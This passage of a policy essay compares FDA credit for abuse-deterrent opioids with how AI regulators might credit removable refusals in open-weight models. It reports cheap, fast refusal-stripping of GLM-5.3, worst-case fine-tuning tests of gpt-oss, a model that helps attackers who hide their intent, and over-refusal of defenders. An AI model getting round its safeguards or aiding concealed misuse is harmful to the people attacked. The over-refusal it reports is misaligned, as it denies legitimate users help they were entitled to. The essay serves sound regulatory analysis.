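Since patients could get the same benefit from the new tablet, the FDA concluded that the original's benefits no longer outweighed its risks.

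The FDA Law Blog (2013) quotes the agency's explanation that it may consider a drug's potential for abuse when assessing its safety. That includes harm to people who were never patients.

OxyContin's patent expired on the day of the decision, according to RAPS. Competitors could still apply through a more expensive approval process, according to another RAPS report (2013), but the cheaper route was closed. The FDA was more cautious about the label, which described the benefit as expected, than about the bar on generics, which took full effect immediately.

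Endo asked for the same treatment for Opana ER, but the FDA (2013) refused. It found that Endo had not withdrawn the original Opana ER for reasons of safety or effectiveness, so generic versions could stay on the market. RAPS notes that, unlike in the earlier case, the original drug already had generic competitors, and a decision in Endo's favour would have forced several products off the market. The FDA did not cite this difference.

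### The votes in September 2020

The FDA's advisers reviewed the evidence from real use ten years after the new OxyContin went on sale. Citeline's *Does Purdue's Reformulated OxyContin ER Really Deter Abuse?* reports that the agency had cancelled an earlier meeting five years before. Purdue presented four studies that the FDA had required, which The Hospitalist (2020) summarises:

| Data | Size | Result |
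|---|---|---|
| People assessed for drug problems or entering treatment | 66,897 assessments | Injecting and snorting fell by up to 52% compared with other opioids |
| Calls to poison centres | 308,465 calls | Calls about intentional OxyContin use fell by up to 28% |
| People entering methadone clinics or other treatment | 63,528 people | OxyContin abuse fell by up to 27% compared with other opioids |
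| Insurance claims | 297,836 patients given OxyContin and 659,673 given other opioids | No evidence of an effect on overdoses |

FDA reviewers could not tell whether the tablet or other trends had caused the fall in poison-centre calls, and they found the third study's results mixed. The committee voted 20 to 7, with one abstention, that the new tablet had meaningfully reduced abuse by routes other than swallowing. Few of those who voted yes rated the evidence as better than moderate. Only two members thought the tablet had reduced OxyContin abuse overall, and one thought it had reduced overdoses.

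The first two votes are compatible. Medical Xpress (2020) reported that FDA staff had found a slight rise in abuse by swallowing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that of every 100 people who abuse a pill, 30 inject or snort it and 70 swallow it. If the number who inject or snort halves and the number who swallow grows by 10%, the total falls only from 100 to 92. A study could easily detect the drop in injecting and snorting but miss the 8% fall overall.

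The overdose study had a different weakness. It followed patients who had received opioids from a pharmacy, so it could have missed many people who bought OxyContin illegally, who may be more likely to tamper with it. Its result is therefore weak evidence that the tablet had no effect on overdoses. But Purdue had not shown that the tablet prevented any overdoses, which a company must do to get credit for preventing them.

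FDA reviewers concluded that it was unclear whether reformulating OxyContin "reduced opioid overdoses or had a net public health benefit", as quoted in the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills. They added that overdoses from substitutes might have more than offset any gain. The agency did not ask the committee to vote on changing the label, according to Citeline's *OxyContin Reformulation Reduced Abuse Via Non-Oral Routes But Not Overall Abuse*.

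### Why the FDA turned against Opana ER

In June 2017, the FDA asked Endo to withdraw the reformulated Opana ER, the first time the agency had tried to remove an opioid from the market because of the consequences of abuse. It reasoned that the pill's benefits might no longer outweigh its risks after people shifted to injecting it and outbreaks followed.

The 2015 guidance had warned that protecting a pill only against snorting could cause such a shift.

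The FDA had turned down Endo's request for an abuse-deterrent claim for Opana ER, so there was no claim to withdraw. Instead, the agency asked Endo to take the drug off the market, counting harm to people who abused it as part of the drug's safety. The FDA had applied the same principle to OxyContin in 2013, in a decision that protected Purdue from generic competition.

### Canada's dispute over a mandate

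In Canada, six companies began making generic versions of the old OxyContin after Purdue's patent expired in 2012. From 2013 to 2017, politicians debated requiring tamper resistance, which would have forced those generics off the market.

*Reframing the Overdose Crisis* traces the Canadian debate through parliamentary records. A House of Commons committee heard from nine witnesses who supported abuse-deterrent pills, five who were sceptical and four who had mixed views. The committee recommended only that Health Canada, the drug regulator, consider the pills' merits. A Senate committee wanted to make abuse deterrence a condition of approval for every prescription opioid that people might abuse. Health Canada proposed regulations in 2015, but the Liberal government abandoned them the next year, and a bill from an individual member of parliament also failed.

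Companies on both sides had money at stake. Purdue's chief executive, Craig Landau, told parliament that OxyContin's "Achilles heel" was how easily people could crush it. In 2014, Purdue ran eight advertisements in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal* for OxyNEO, the harder tablet it sold in Canada. The generic manufacturers' association replied that its members sold the drug for less and did not promote it to doctors.

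Other supporters of a mandate had different reasons. The pharmacists' association said stocking crushable pills made robberies more likely, and the head of the Assembly of First Nations worried about addiction in Indigenous communities. But a hard tablet is just as addictive when people swallow it, so a mandate would have done less to reduce addiction than some supporters hoped.

Health Canada's officials argued that they had to judge a drug by its risks to the patients it was meant for. They thought the American system was more flexible because it let regulators also consider abuse by other people. A regulator following the Canadian approach would struggle to credit a pill for reducing such abuse, or to count it against the pill if people shifted toward injecting.

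Dropping the mandate seems reasonable, since most opioid deaths in Canada did not involve tampering. With the mandate, Parliament would have given Purdue back much of its market to protect against a minority of the harm.

### Market protection and prices

Purdue's internal documents suggest that it valued tamper resistance partly as protection from competitors. DiMario and colleagues found that the company pursued a new formula after a court ruled in 2004 that its patents were unenforceable. In January 2005 a consultant from McKinsey, which was advising Purdue, wrote that patents on the new version would not protect sales if cheap copies of the old version were available. The consultant expected those copies to reach the market unless the FDA required abuse resistance in all oxycodone products.

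Purdue won its appeal in 2006 and slowed the work. It returned to the idea a few years later, as federal regulation of opioids tightened. The FDA's 2013 decision stopped new generic copies of the original OxyContin from being approved through the usual route, but it did not go as far as the requirement the consultant had described.

DiMario and colleagues acknowledge that their archive is incomplete and that they can't rule out other motives. A company can profit from a useful product, so Purdue's motives don't show whether the tablet worked. But they give regulators a good reason to rely on independent evidence when a safety claim would also keep out competitors.

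The effect on prices is harder to establish. *Reframing the Overdose Crisis* cites a five- to fifteen-fold rise between 2010 and 2012 in spending by Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. It attributes the rise to a US mandate for abuse-deterrent pills, but the United States had no such mandate, so the figure is weak evidence of what one would cost. Abuse-deterrent pills made up only 2% of US opioid prescriptions in 2019, which limits both their total cost and the good they could do.

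### What doctors took the label to mean

Catherine Hwang and colleagues surveyed American primary care doctors in 2014, and 46% wrongly said that abuse-deterrent opioids were less addictive than other versions.

 

Patients can become addicted to opioids they swallow exactly as prescribed, and a hard tablet does not prevent that. Because "abuse-deterrent" sounds like a general promise of safety, a doctor may believe otherwise and prescribe opioids more freely, which could undo some of the tablet's benefit. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

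At the 2020 meeting, the pain specialist Michael Sprintz warned that these pills might give doctors "a false sense of security". Some members preferred the term "crush resistant", mainly because they thought "abuse deterrent" stigmatised patients. That term would also be more accurate, since it describes the tablet rather than its effect on what people do with it. FDA staff were considering alternative wording at the time, according to Medical Xpress.

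In July 2026, the FDA's web page *Abuse-Deterrent Opioid Analgesics* still used the old term. The FDA says there that the pills are not "abuse- or addiction-proof" and may not prevent overdoses, but it still encourages companies to develop them and looks forward to a time when most or all opioids are harder to abuse.

More recently, the FDA has examined risks that tamper resistance can't remove. In May 2025, its advisers discussed two large studies of addiction and overdose among patients on long-term opioids (FDA minutes, 2025).

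### Conditions for giving credit

OxyContin's 2013 label held up fairly well because it mentioned only injecting and snorting. If the label had included a claim of less abuse overall, the 2020 review would not have supported it. Limiting a claim to the route tested also helps doctors see which problems remain, as long as the product's name doesn't suggest something broader.

Evidence gathered after release is more useful when regulators plan for it early and set a deadline. By 2020, changes in prescribing, treatment and policing had made it hard to isolate the tablet's effect. Jon Zibbell, a public health scientist who voted against Purdue on the first question, complained that researchers had had years to do better studies. The 2015 guidance asks companies to measure abuse before the change and choose comparison drugs in advance, which should help.

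Regulators also need to be able to withdraw credit for tamper resistance. The FDA can revise a label, but it first has to justify the change. If a tamper-resistance claim expired after five years unless new studies confirmed it, the company that profits from the claim would have to supply the evidence instead. Any protection from competition should expire under the same rule, because a bar on cheaper products can cost patients money long after the evidence for it has weakened.

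## How AI regulators should count removable safeguards

The FDA gave the new OxyContin credit for being harder to inject and snort, but not for preventing overdoses. AI regulators should similarly give refusals in open-weight models some credit for reducing harms that many people would cause on impulse, but almost none for preventing a catastrophe that a single determined group could cause.

No regulator appears to have adopted such a rule. The European Union comes closest, because it expects developers to plan for their safeguards being removed, but it lets developers decide how much credit a safeguard deserves.

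### What the EU requires of open-weight models

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced abilities. The law presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic calculations. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, can also classify other models as posing systemic risk. The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice assumed that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

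Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, such as technical documentation for the authorities. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they lose this exemption if their model poses systemic risk. They must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, as the developer of a closed model would have to.

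Z.ai's own publicity suggests that GLM-5.3 belongs in this class. Under the Act, a model has high-impact capabilities if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. According to ITHome's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重* (2026), the company said the model was level with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on an index of general ability.

A developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class, but it can't use refusals as the reason. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) reject the argument that safeguards make a highly capable model free of systemic risk. Refusals can get some credit later, when the developer has to show that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

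Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out one way to show this. Signing the Code is voluntary. Several of its commitments bear directly on removable safeguards:

| Stage | What a company that signs the Code agrees to do |
|---|---|
| Identifying risks | Consider its release plans, and how easily people could remove the safeguards, as possible sources of risk |
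| Testing the model | Bring out its abilities at least as well as likely misusers could |
| Choosing safeguards | Make them robust enough against fine-tuning attacks, given how it will release the model |
| Deciding whether the risk is acceptable | Leave a safety margin in case people get around the safeguards or switch them off |
| Reporting to the EU's AI Office | Compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities |

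The comparison in the last row could show how much a safeguard helps. If removing it costs a few thousand dollars, the two estimates should be almost the same for any attacker with that much money. But the Code doesn't define how robust a safeguard must be, and each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Two companies could therefore give the same safeguard very different amounts of credit.

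OpenAI and Mistral, which release open-weight models, have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta are not listed as signatories. They still have to obey the Act when they offer models in the EU, but they can prove compliance another way.

### Who answers for a stripped copy

Someone who modifies a model can take on a developer's duties under the AI Act. The European Commission expects this only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the person can't find out or estimate the original's training computing for a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

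Removing refusals takes far less computing than the threshold. Anthropic used about 2,200 GPU-hours to remove them from GLM-5.3. Even if each GPU had performed 10^15 operations per second, the total would have been about 8 × 10^21, roughly one four-hundredth of the threshold. Someone who removes a model's refusals will therefore almost never count as its developer, although removing them may change the risk more than a much larger modification would. A company that used a hundred times as much computing to improve GLM-5.3's Portuguese would also stay below the threshold.

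The threshold is only a guide, so the Commission could in principle treat someone who uploads a model stripped of its safeguards as its developer. That might work against the Palo Alto startup if it sold its service in Europe, but it would achieve little against an anonymous hobbyist.

It makes more sense to hold the original developer responsible for foreseeing copies with the safeguards removed. The Commission's guidelines indirectly support this, because they shift duties to whoever makes a very large modification partly on the grounds that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how it will change the risk. But any developer can foresee that people will remove its model's safeguards, since they have done so with many other models.

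The Code is less clear on this point. When a company assesses systemic risk, the "model" it assesses generally includes versions with few or no safeguards. Samwald and colleagues don't specify whether that includes copies whose safeguards strangers have removed. A company could read the definition as covering only versions it made itself, and the Commission should rule out that reading.

### What American rules cover

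A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, as Lawfare reported in October. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't check whether it treats open-weight models differently or calls for testing models with their safeguards removed. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, August) reported that the administration also appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models.

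California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and it has no exemption for open weights. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The computing a developer uses to fine-tune its own model counts toward the threshold, but the law has no rule for assessing a copy whose safeguards someone else has removed.

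An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care against critical harms from modified copies of their models, unless someone else had fine-tuned a copy so heavily that it counted as a new model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, but it covered modified copies more clearly than the EU's Code does.

### Four ways to count the same refusals

A regulator could count refusals in at least four ways, and GLM-5.3 shows how far apart the results would be:

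| Rule | What the regulator measures | Credit for GLM-5.3's refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit as shipped | How often the original model refuses | High, because it refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests |
| No credit | What the model can do once testers have stripped it | None |
| Credit discounted by removal cost and time | How much money and time removal takes | Very low, because removal cost $4,400 and a stripped version appeared within three days |
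| Separate credit for each kind of user and harm | Who gives up when the model refuses, and what harm they would have done | Some against impulsive misuse, almost none against skilled attackers |

The best argument for giving removable safeguards full credit is that many people run a model without modifying it, so its refusals affect what they get. A regulator can easily measure those refusals by sending the model a set of requests. Full credit also leaves responsibility for a model whose safeguards have been removed with the person who removed them, much as the law usually blames the owner who saws off a shotgun rather than the manufacturer.

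But an attacker can choose which copy to run. Two models that both refuse 95% of harmful requests would get the same score even if removing the safeguards cost $20 for one and $20,000 for the other. A regulator that relied on this score would be applying results from users who haven't tried to get around the safeguards to those who have.

### No credit, and OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI took the opposite approach before it released its open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. In its tests, it assumed that someone would remove the model's refusals, and it also fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (Wallace et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

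For biology, they trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, let it browse the web and rewarded good answers. For hacking, they trained it on security puzzles that it had to solve by writing and running code. They then compared the altered model with other open-weight and closed models.

The altered gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it didn't substantially advance what was already available. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

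The assumption behind the test proved correct. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed have since appeared. Those copies didn't undermine OpenAI's reasons for releasing the model, because OpenAI had judged it by its abilities.

This approach also rewards lasting protections. If a developer keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model and fine-tuning can't put it back, the altered model will score lower, so the developer gets credit without a special rule for filtering.

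However, the result depends heavily on how hard the testers try. A company that wants to release its model has little reason to keep looking for a better attack after a reassuring result. Even an honest estimate goes out of date, because people later find better ways to train the model or connect it to new tools. Regulators could reduce both problems by having outsiders repeat the test and by adding a margin for later improvements, as the Code already requires.

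Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a baseline that keeps changing, a familiar weakness of marginal-risk estimates. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. A careful developer can then argue that its own model adds little risk because a careless developer's model is already available.

The Code has a similar weakness. It excuses a company from protecting a model's weights against theft if any open-weight model is more capable. This is sensible for a single company, because thieves gain little from stealing a model worse than one they can download. But one badly assessed open-weight release can reduce the duties of every company with a less capable model.

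The no-credit rule also leaves out everyone who never removes a model's safeguards. It fits OpenAI's question of whether gpt-oss could help cause a catastrophe. It would be a poor way to decide whether a model is suitable for a school, where the default behaviour matters much more than what a skilled person could turn the model into.

### A discount for easy removal

A regulator could instead give a safeguard more credit the longer it takes and the more it costs to remove. This would reward developers for making safeguards more tamper-resistant, which neither full credit nor no credit does. It would also give developers credit for delaying removal, which can be useful.

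The regulator would have to choose an attacker to measure the cost against. The Code already describes one in its rules on theft, which require companies protecting unreleased weights to consider outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. Removing GLM-5.3's refusals cost less than 1% of that budget. If companies have to plan for such a group before release, it would be inconsistent to assume after release that the group couldn't spend a few thousand dollars on computing.

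For people who can download a stripped copy, the discount should depend on how soon the first good one appears, not on cost.

Nobody can reliably predict when someone will remove a model's safeguards. Published defences often withstand their inventors' attacks and then fail against other people's, so regulators should give little weight to a developer's own estimate. A regulator could ask the developer to offer a reward to anyone who privately submits a version of the model with the safeguards removed and most of its abilities intact. If someone collected $50,000 within a week, the developer would know before release that the safeguards can be removed quickly. An unclaimed reward would be weaker evidence that they are hard to remove, since skilled attackers may keep their methods to themselves.

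### Separate credit for each harm

The FDA limits a pill's label to the routes of abuse that the evidence covers. An AI regulator could similarly estimate a safeguard's credit separately for each harm. Let *w* be the share of a harm that a group of users would cause without the safeguard, and let *q* be the share of that group who give up when the model refuses. If people in a group would each do about the same amount of harm, the credit is the sum of *w* × *q* over all groups.

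Suppose that a regulator is assessing one open-weight model for two harms. One is harassment, which takes little skill and which thousands of people might commit. The other is a biological attack that would need one determined group. These figures are invented:

| Harm | Who would cause it | Share of the harm (*w*) | Share who give up (*q*) | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | People acting on impulse | 50% | 80% | 40% |
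| Harassment | Opportunists | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Harassment | Determined harassers | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Biological attack | One determined group | 100% | 2% | 2% |

The same safeguard gets 60.5% credit against harassment and 2% against the biological attack. If the model without safeguards would add 10,000 cases of harassment a year, the safeguard cuts that to 3,950. If it would add a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of the attack, the safeguard cuts that only to 0.98 in 1,000.

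Now suppose the regulator won't accept a chance of attack above 0.5 in 1,000, so the model fails. If the regulator had instead measured how many users give up overall, it would have found about 60%, because nearly all the users in that measurement would have been trying to harass someone. Applying that figure to the attack would have lowered the estimated chance to 0.4 in 1,000, and the model would have passed.

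The credit for harassment is less certain than the attack result because it depends on how easily people can find a stripped copy. If a cheap hosted service reduced the share of opportunists who give up from 50% to 10%, the credit would fall from 60.5% to 44.5%. The attack result depends much less on how many people give up. Even if the determined group were five times as likely to do so, the chance of an attack would still be 0.9 in 1,000.

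The main objection to separate credits is that nobody has data on who gives up, so a regulator would have to start with guesses. Developers could also describe a harm in whatever way earned the most credit. Ransomware, for example, attracts both careless opportunists and organised gangs, and a developer could emphasise whichever group earned more.

Neither problem is a good reason to prefer a single score, which relies on the same guesses without showing them. Where a harm could fit two descriptions, the regulator can use the lower credit until the developer has evidence for the higher one. For catastrophes, the regulator hardly needs the data, because it can assume that a determined group will remove the model's safeguards and assess the model the way OpenAI assessed gpt-oss.

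### How regulators treat adjustable engines and radio scanners

AI regulators would have a precedent for judging a product by what its owner can turn it into. In 2004, the US Environmental Protection Agency wrote new emission rules for off-road diesel engines that required engines with adjustable settings to meet the limits at every setting within their physical range. The agency could choose the setting for a test, so a manufacturer couldn't pass with an engine that met the limits when delivered but that its owner could make exceed them with a screwdriver.

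A setting didn't count as adjustable if the manufacturer had permanently sealed it or if people couldn't normally reach it with ordinary tools. That rule is sensible, but under it an open-weight model's safeguards would count as adjustable, because nobody can seal the weights and fine-tuning is the ordinary way to adapt a model. A regulator that followed this approach would test the model with its safeguards removed.

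The comparison with engines is imperfect because an engine's settings have a limited range, whereas people can fine-tune a model in countless ways and add knowledge it lacked. Testers can't try every modification, so the regulator would need to limit the tests, for example to what a skilled team could do with a given budget.

The Federal Communications Commission went further with radio scanners. In the 1990s, it banned the sale of new scanners that could pick up mobile phone calls or that users could readily alter to do so. A scanner counted as readily alterable if, for example, someone could unlock the forbidden frequencies by changing a simple component or reprogramming a chip. The FCC later also required manufacturers to design scanners that would probably stop working if anyone tried to modify them.

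By definition, no removable safeguard could meet that last requirement. Applied to AI, the rule would in effect ban releasing the weights of any model with a dangerous ability. Scanner owners lost a few frequencies, but users would lose all of the model's lawful uses. Whether users can readily alter a safeguard therefore seems a better test of how much credit it should get than of whether anyone may release the model.

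An altered scanner also lets only its owner listen in. One model with its safeguards removed can serve everyone, so regulators have a stronger reason to count alterations to models than they had to count alterations to scanners.

### How credit changes what developers do

If regulators give no credit for refusals, some developers may stop training models to refuse. Safety training costs money, and customers complain when a model refuses harmless requests. A developer assessed only on the version with its safeguards removed could save that money and sell a more permissive product.

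OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse harmful requests, even though it had assessed the model on the assumption that someone would undo that training. Other developers might not do the same, especially if they have less of a reputation to protect. It would be safer for regulators to require basic refusals but not count them as protection against catastrophes, just as car makers must fit seat belts but can't use them to justify worse brakes.

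Full credit creates the opposite problem, because it rewards developers for a good refusal score whether or not the model is safer. The easiest way to raise the score is to train the model to recognise the kind of request that appears in tests. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 showed that a model can refuse most openly malicious requests and still help with an attack when the user states no bad intent. A developer could train such a model to refuse every openly malicious request, and it would still be just as useful to a criminal who hides their intent.

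A higher refusal rate can also do harm, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused to help it investigate a break-in. Any score for refusals should therefore include requests from defenders and patients, and deduct points when the model refuses them.

### Credit for filtered data and staged release

In biology, filtering dangerous material out of the training data deserves more credit than refusals because it has withstood much longer attacks. The regulator would still need to know how much data the developer filtered and how much computing power the filtering used. Casper and colleagues note that model documentation frequently omits these details, which makes results hard to compare.

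They also describe several ways filtering might fail at larger scale. A filter that works in English may miss the same material in other languages. Larger models might learn a topic from the few documents that slip through, or piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless text. A developer may discover such a failure only after a long and expensive training run. Regulators should therefore base credit on tests of the finished model, conducted after a serious attempt to teach it the missing material, rather than on the developer's description of its filter.

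Regulators can also give credit for staged release, which the Code lists as a possible safeguard and which can include withholding the weights at first. Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 two weeks before it published the weights. The company admitted that the model's hacking abilities had developed faster than it expected. According to Z.ai figures reported by KIberblick, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks, compared with 24.4 for its predecessor.

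Partners could use those two weeks to fix flaws before attackers had the same tool. Z.ai could also have postponed the release if its tests had gone badly.

A regulator could estimate the benefit to defenders by counting fixes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers could use the model to find 1,000 serious flaws. If partners fix 400 of them during the hold and users install three-quarters of those fixes in time, the regulator would give the hold 30% credit against attacks on the 1,000 flaws, and no credit against fraud or biological weapons.

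Z.ai claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity, according to Axios. That is encouraging, but the total covers several models and doesn't measure how many flaws were fixed during the two weeks. A developer that wants credit for a hold should have to report the number fixed in that time.

Two weeks was also a short time for outsiders to test the model. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 working days for evaluating most systemic risks, and GLM-5.3's hold lasted ten. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on July 8, 2026, 22 days after the weights came out. Its assessment of GLM-5.3 came 20 days after release. If CAISI had started on the day Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and taken as long as it did with GLM-5.2, it would still have finished about a week after the weights came out.

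Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, go further and propose making openness depend on demonstrated safety, with stricter conditions for more advanced models. In a later article, they suggest that some weights might go only to verified users. Restricting access in this way would slow the spread of a dangerous model, but a single leak would make the weights available to everyone. A regulator should give such a scheme credit only for as long as the weights stay private.

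Licence terms deserve even less credit. According to ITHome, Z.ai's licence requires a security review only from organisations that have annual revenue above $10 billion and want to offer GLM-5.3 as a service. Criminals can ignore the licence, and almost no legitimate user is large enough for the review to apply. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Meta's open-weight models ended up in Chinese military use despite a ban in their licence.

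### Who would check after release

An open-weight model is easier to check than a closed one in one respect, because anyone can download and test it without permission. CAISI, AISI, Japan's AI Safety Institute and a competitor, Anthropic, have all tested Z.ai's models, but none of them can recall a model after finding a problem.

The EU's AI Office has more power over developers. It can ask them for information, and since August 2, 2026, the Commission can fine them. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests on August 24, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk. The office has also set up channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

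The Code suggests useful things to monitor, including software repositories, known malware and public forums. For an open-weight model, the developer should also have to search for copies with the safeguards removed and test the best ones. A regulator could then compare the results with the developer's predictions and give the developer's next model less credit if those predictions were too optimistic.

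Some of the Code's other remedies, such as withdrawing or recalling a model, don't affect copies people have already downloaded. Fines and limits on a company's hosted service can still discourage the company from being careless next time.

The deadlines are also too loose for open weights. Companies normally have to give the AI Office their safety report by the time a model goes on the market, but a company acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 working days later. For a closed model, a three-week delay may do little harm, because the developer can still change the model's safeguards. But a version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed was available three days after the weights came out.

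For open-weight models, the AI Office should require the full report before the weights become public, and the report should assess the model with its safeguards removed. Developers would then have to justify releasing the version that attackers will use while they can still decide not to release it.
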